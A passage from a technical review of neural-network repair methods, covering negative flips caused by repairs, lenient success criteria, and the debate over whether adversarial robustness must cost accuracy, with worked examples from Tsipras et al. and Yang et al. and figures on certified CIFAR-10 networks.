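Of the 80 combinations of method and collection, 63 gave usable results, and only 11 of those corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. The averages also leave out five cases in which accuracy fell by more than 10%, all with whole-network methods. The layer figures come from only two methods, so the low rate of negative flips may not hold for other methods.

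Even REASSURE caused negative flips on 0.14% of the MNIST test images, or about 7 of 5,000. You et al. do not explain this, but they report that the tool needs three consecutive fully connected layers. It may therefore have patched the later part of the network, where Fu and Li's guarantee covers features instead of pixels.

None of the 16 methods had both the best repair results and the fewest side effects. You et al. suggest combining the predictions of the old and repaired networks, which in their example reduced negative flips while keeping accuracy fairly high. They measured average results but did not test whether particular repaired images kept their new labels.

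Repair studies often count a repair as successful even if it introduces new errors. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires only that accuracy on ordinary images fall by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a repair tested on 10,000 images could cause errors on 1,000 that were previously classified correctly and still pass if it corrected 800 others.

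### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Region repair makes a network robust around chosen images. If robustness always reduced accuracy, repairing enough regions would cause errors on other images, whatever the method.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an example in which making a classifier robust unavoidably lowers its accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. The many other features are each only weakly related to the label. For example, there could be 10,000 of them, each equal to 0.03 × y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them shrinks the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

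An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 turns 0.03 × y into −0.03 × y. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, while the strong feature barely changes.

No classifier can do well in both situations, because which features are right when the strong and weak ones point to different classes depends on whether there is an attack. Without an attack, they disagree about 5% of the time, and the weak features are then almost always right. A classifier with at most 1% errors can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is then right. The classifier still follows it in at most a fifth of these cases, so its accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its ordinary accuracy is almost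 five points lower than it could be.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, so it can't turn one of these images into another. They prove that if images from different classes are always more than 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r, such as one that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. They attribute the accuracy that robust classifiers lose in practice to current training methods.

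The two results don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the data. Measuring distances between sampled images can't settle which assumption fits real images. In the 2019 example, two points usually differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, so a sample would look extremely well separated. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that data.

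Human vision is better evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion. People recognise most clear photographs just as well after changes of 8/255 per pixel, so there is a way to classify them that is both accurate and robust. At much larger radii, such as 0.4 on MNIST, accuracy and robustness do conflict, because the changes can alter what people see.

Current certified networks are still much less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. Those in the 2026 competition that were trained for a radius of 8/255 classify only about 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 93% for the ordinary ResNet-18. Part of this loss comes from making the networks easy to verify. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network without certificates that classified about 94% of unaltered images correctly and about 74% under strong attacks at 8/255. They used a very large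 network and many generated training images, and the attacks may have missed some weaknesses, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to certification alone. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt is further evidence that part of the loss comes from how certified networks are built, since it improved on both the ordinary and the certified accuracy of earlier networks of its kind.

The separation result means that repairing small boxes need not cause any loss elsewhere. If boxes around images of different classes do not overlap, some classifier labels all of them correctly and keeps the old network's labels everywhere else. The one-point loss after ProRepair's small CIFAR-10 repairs was therefore not mathematically necessary and came from the method and the network it repaired.
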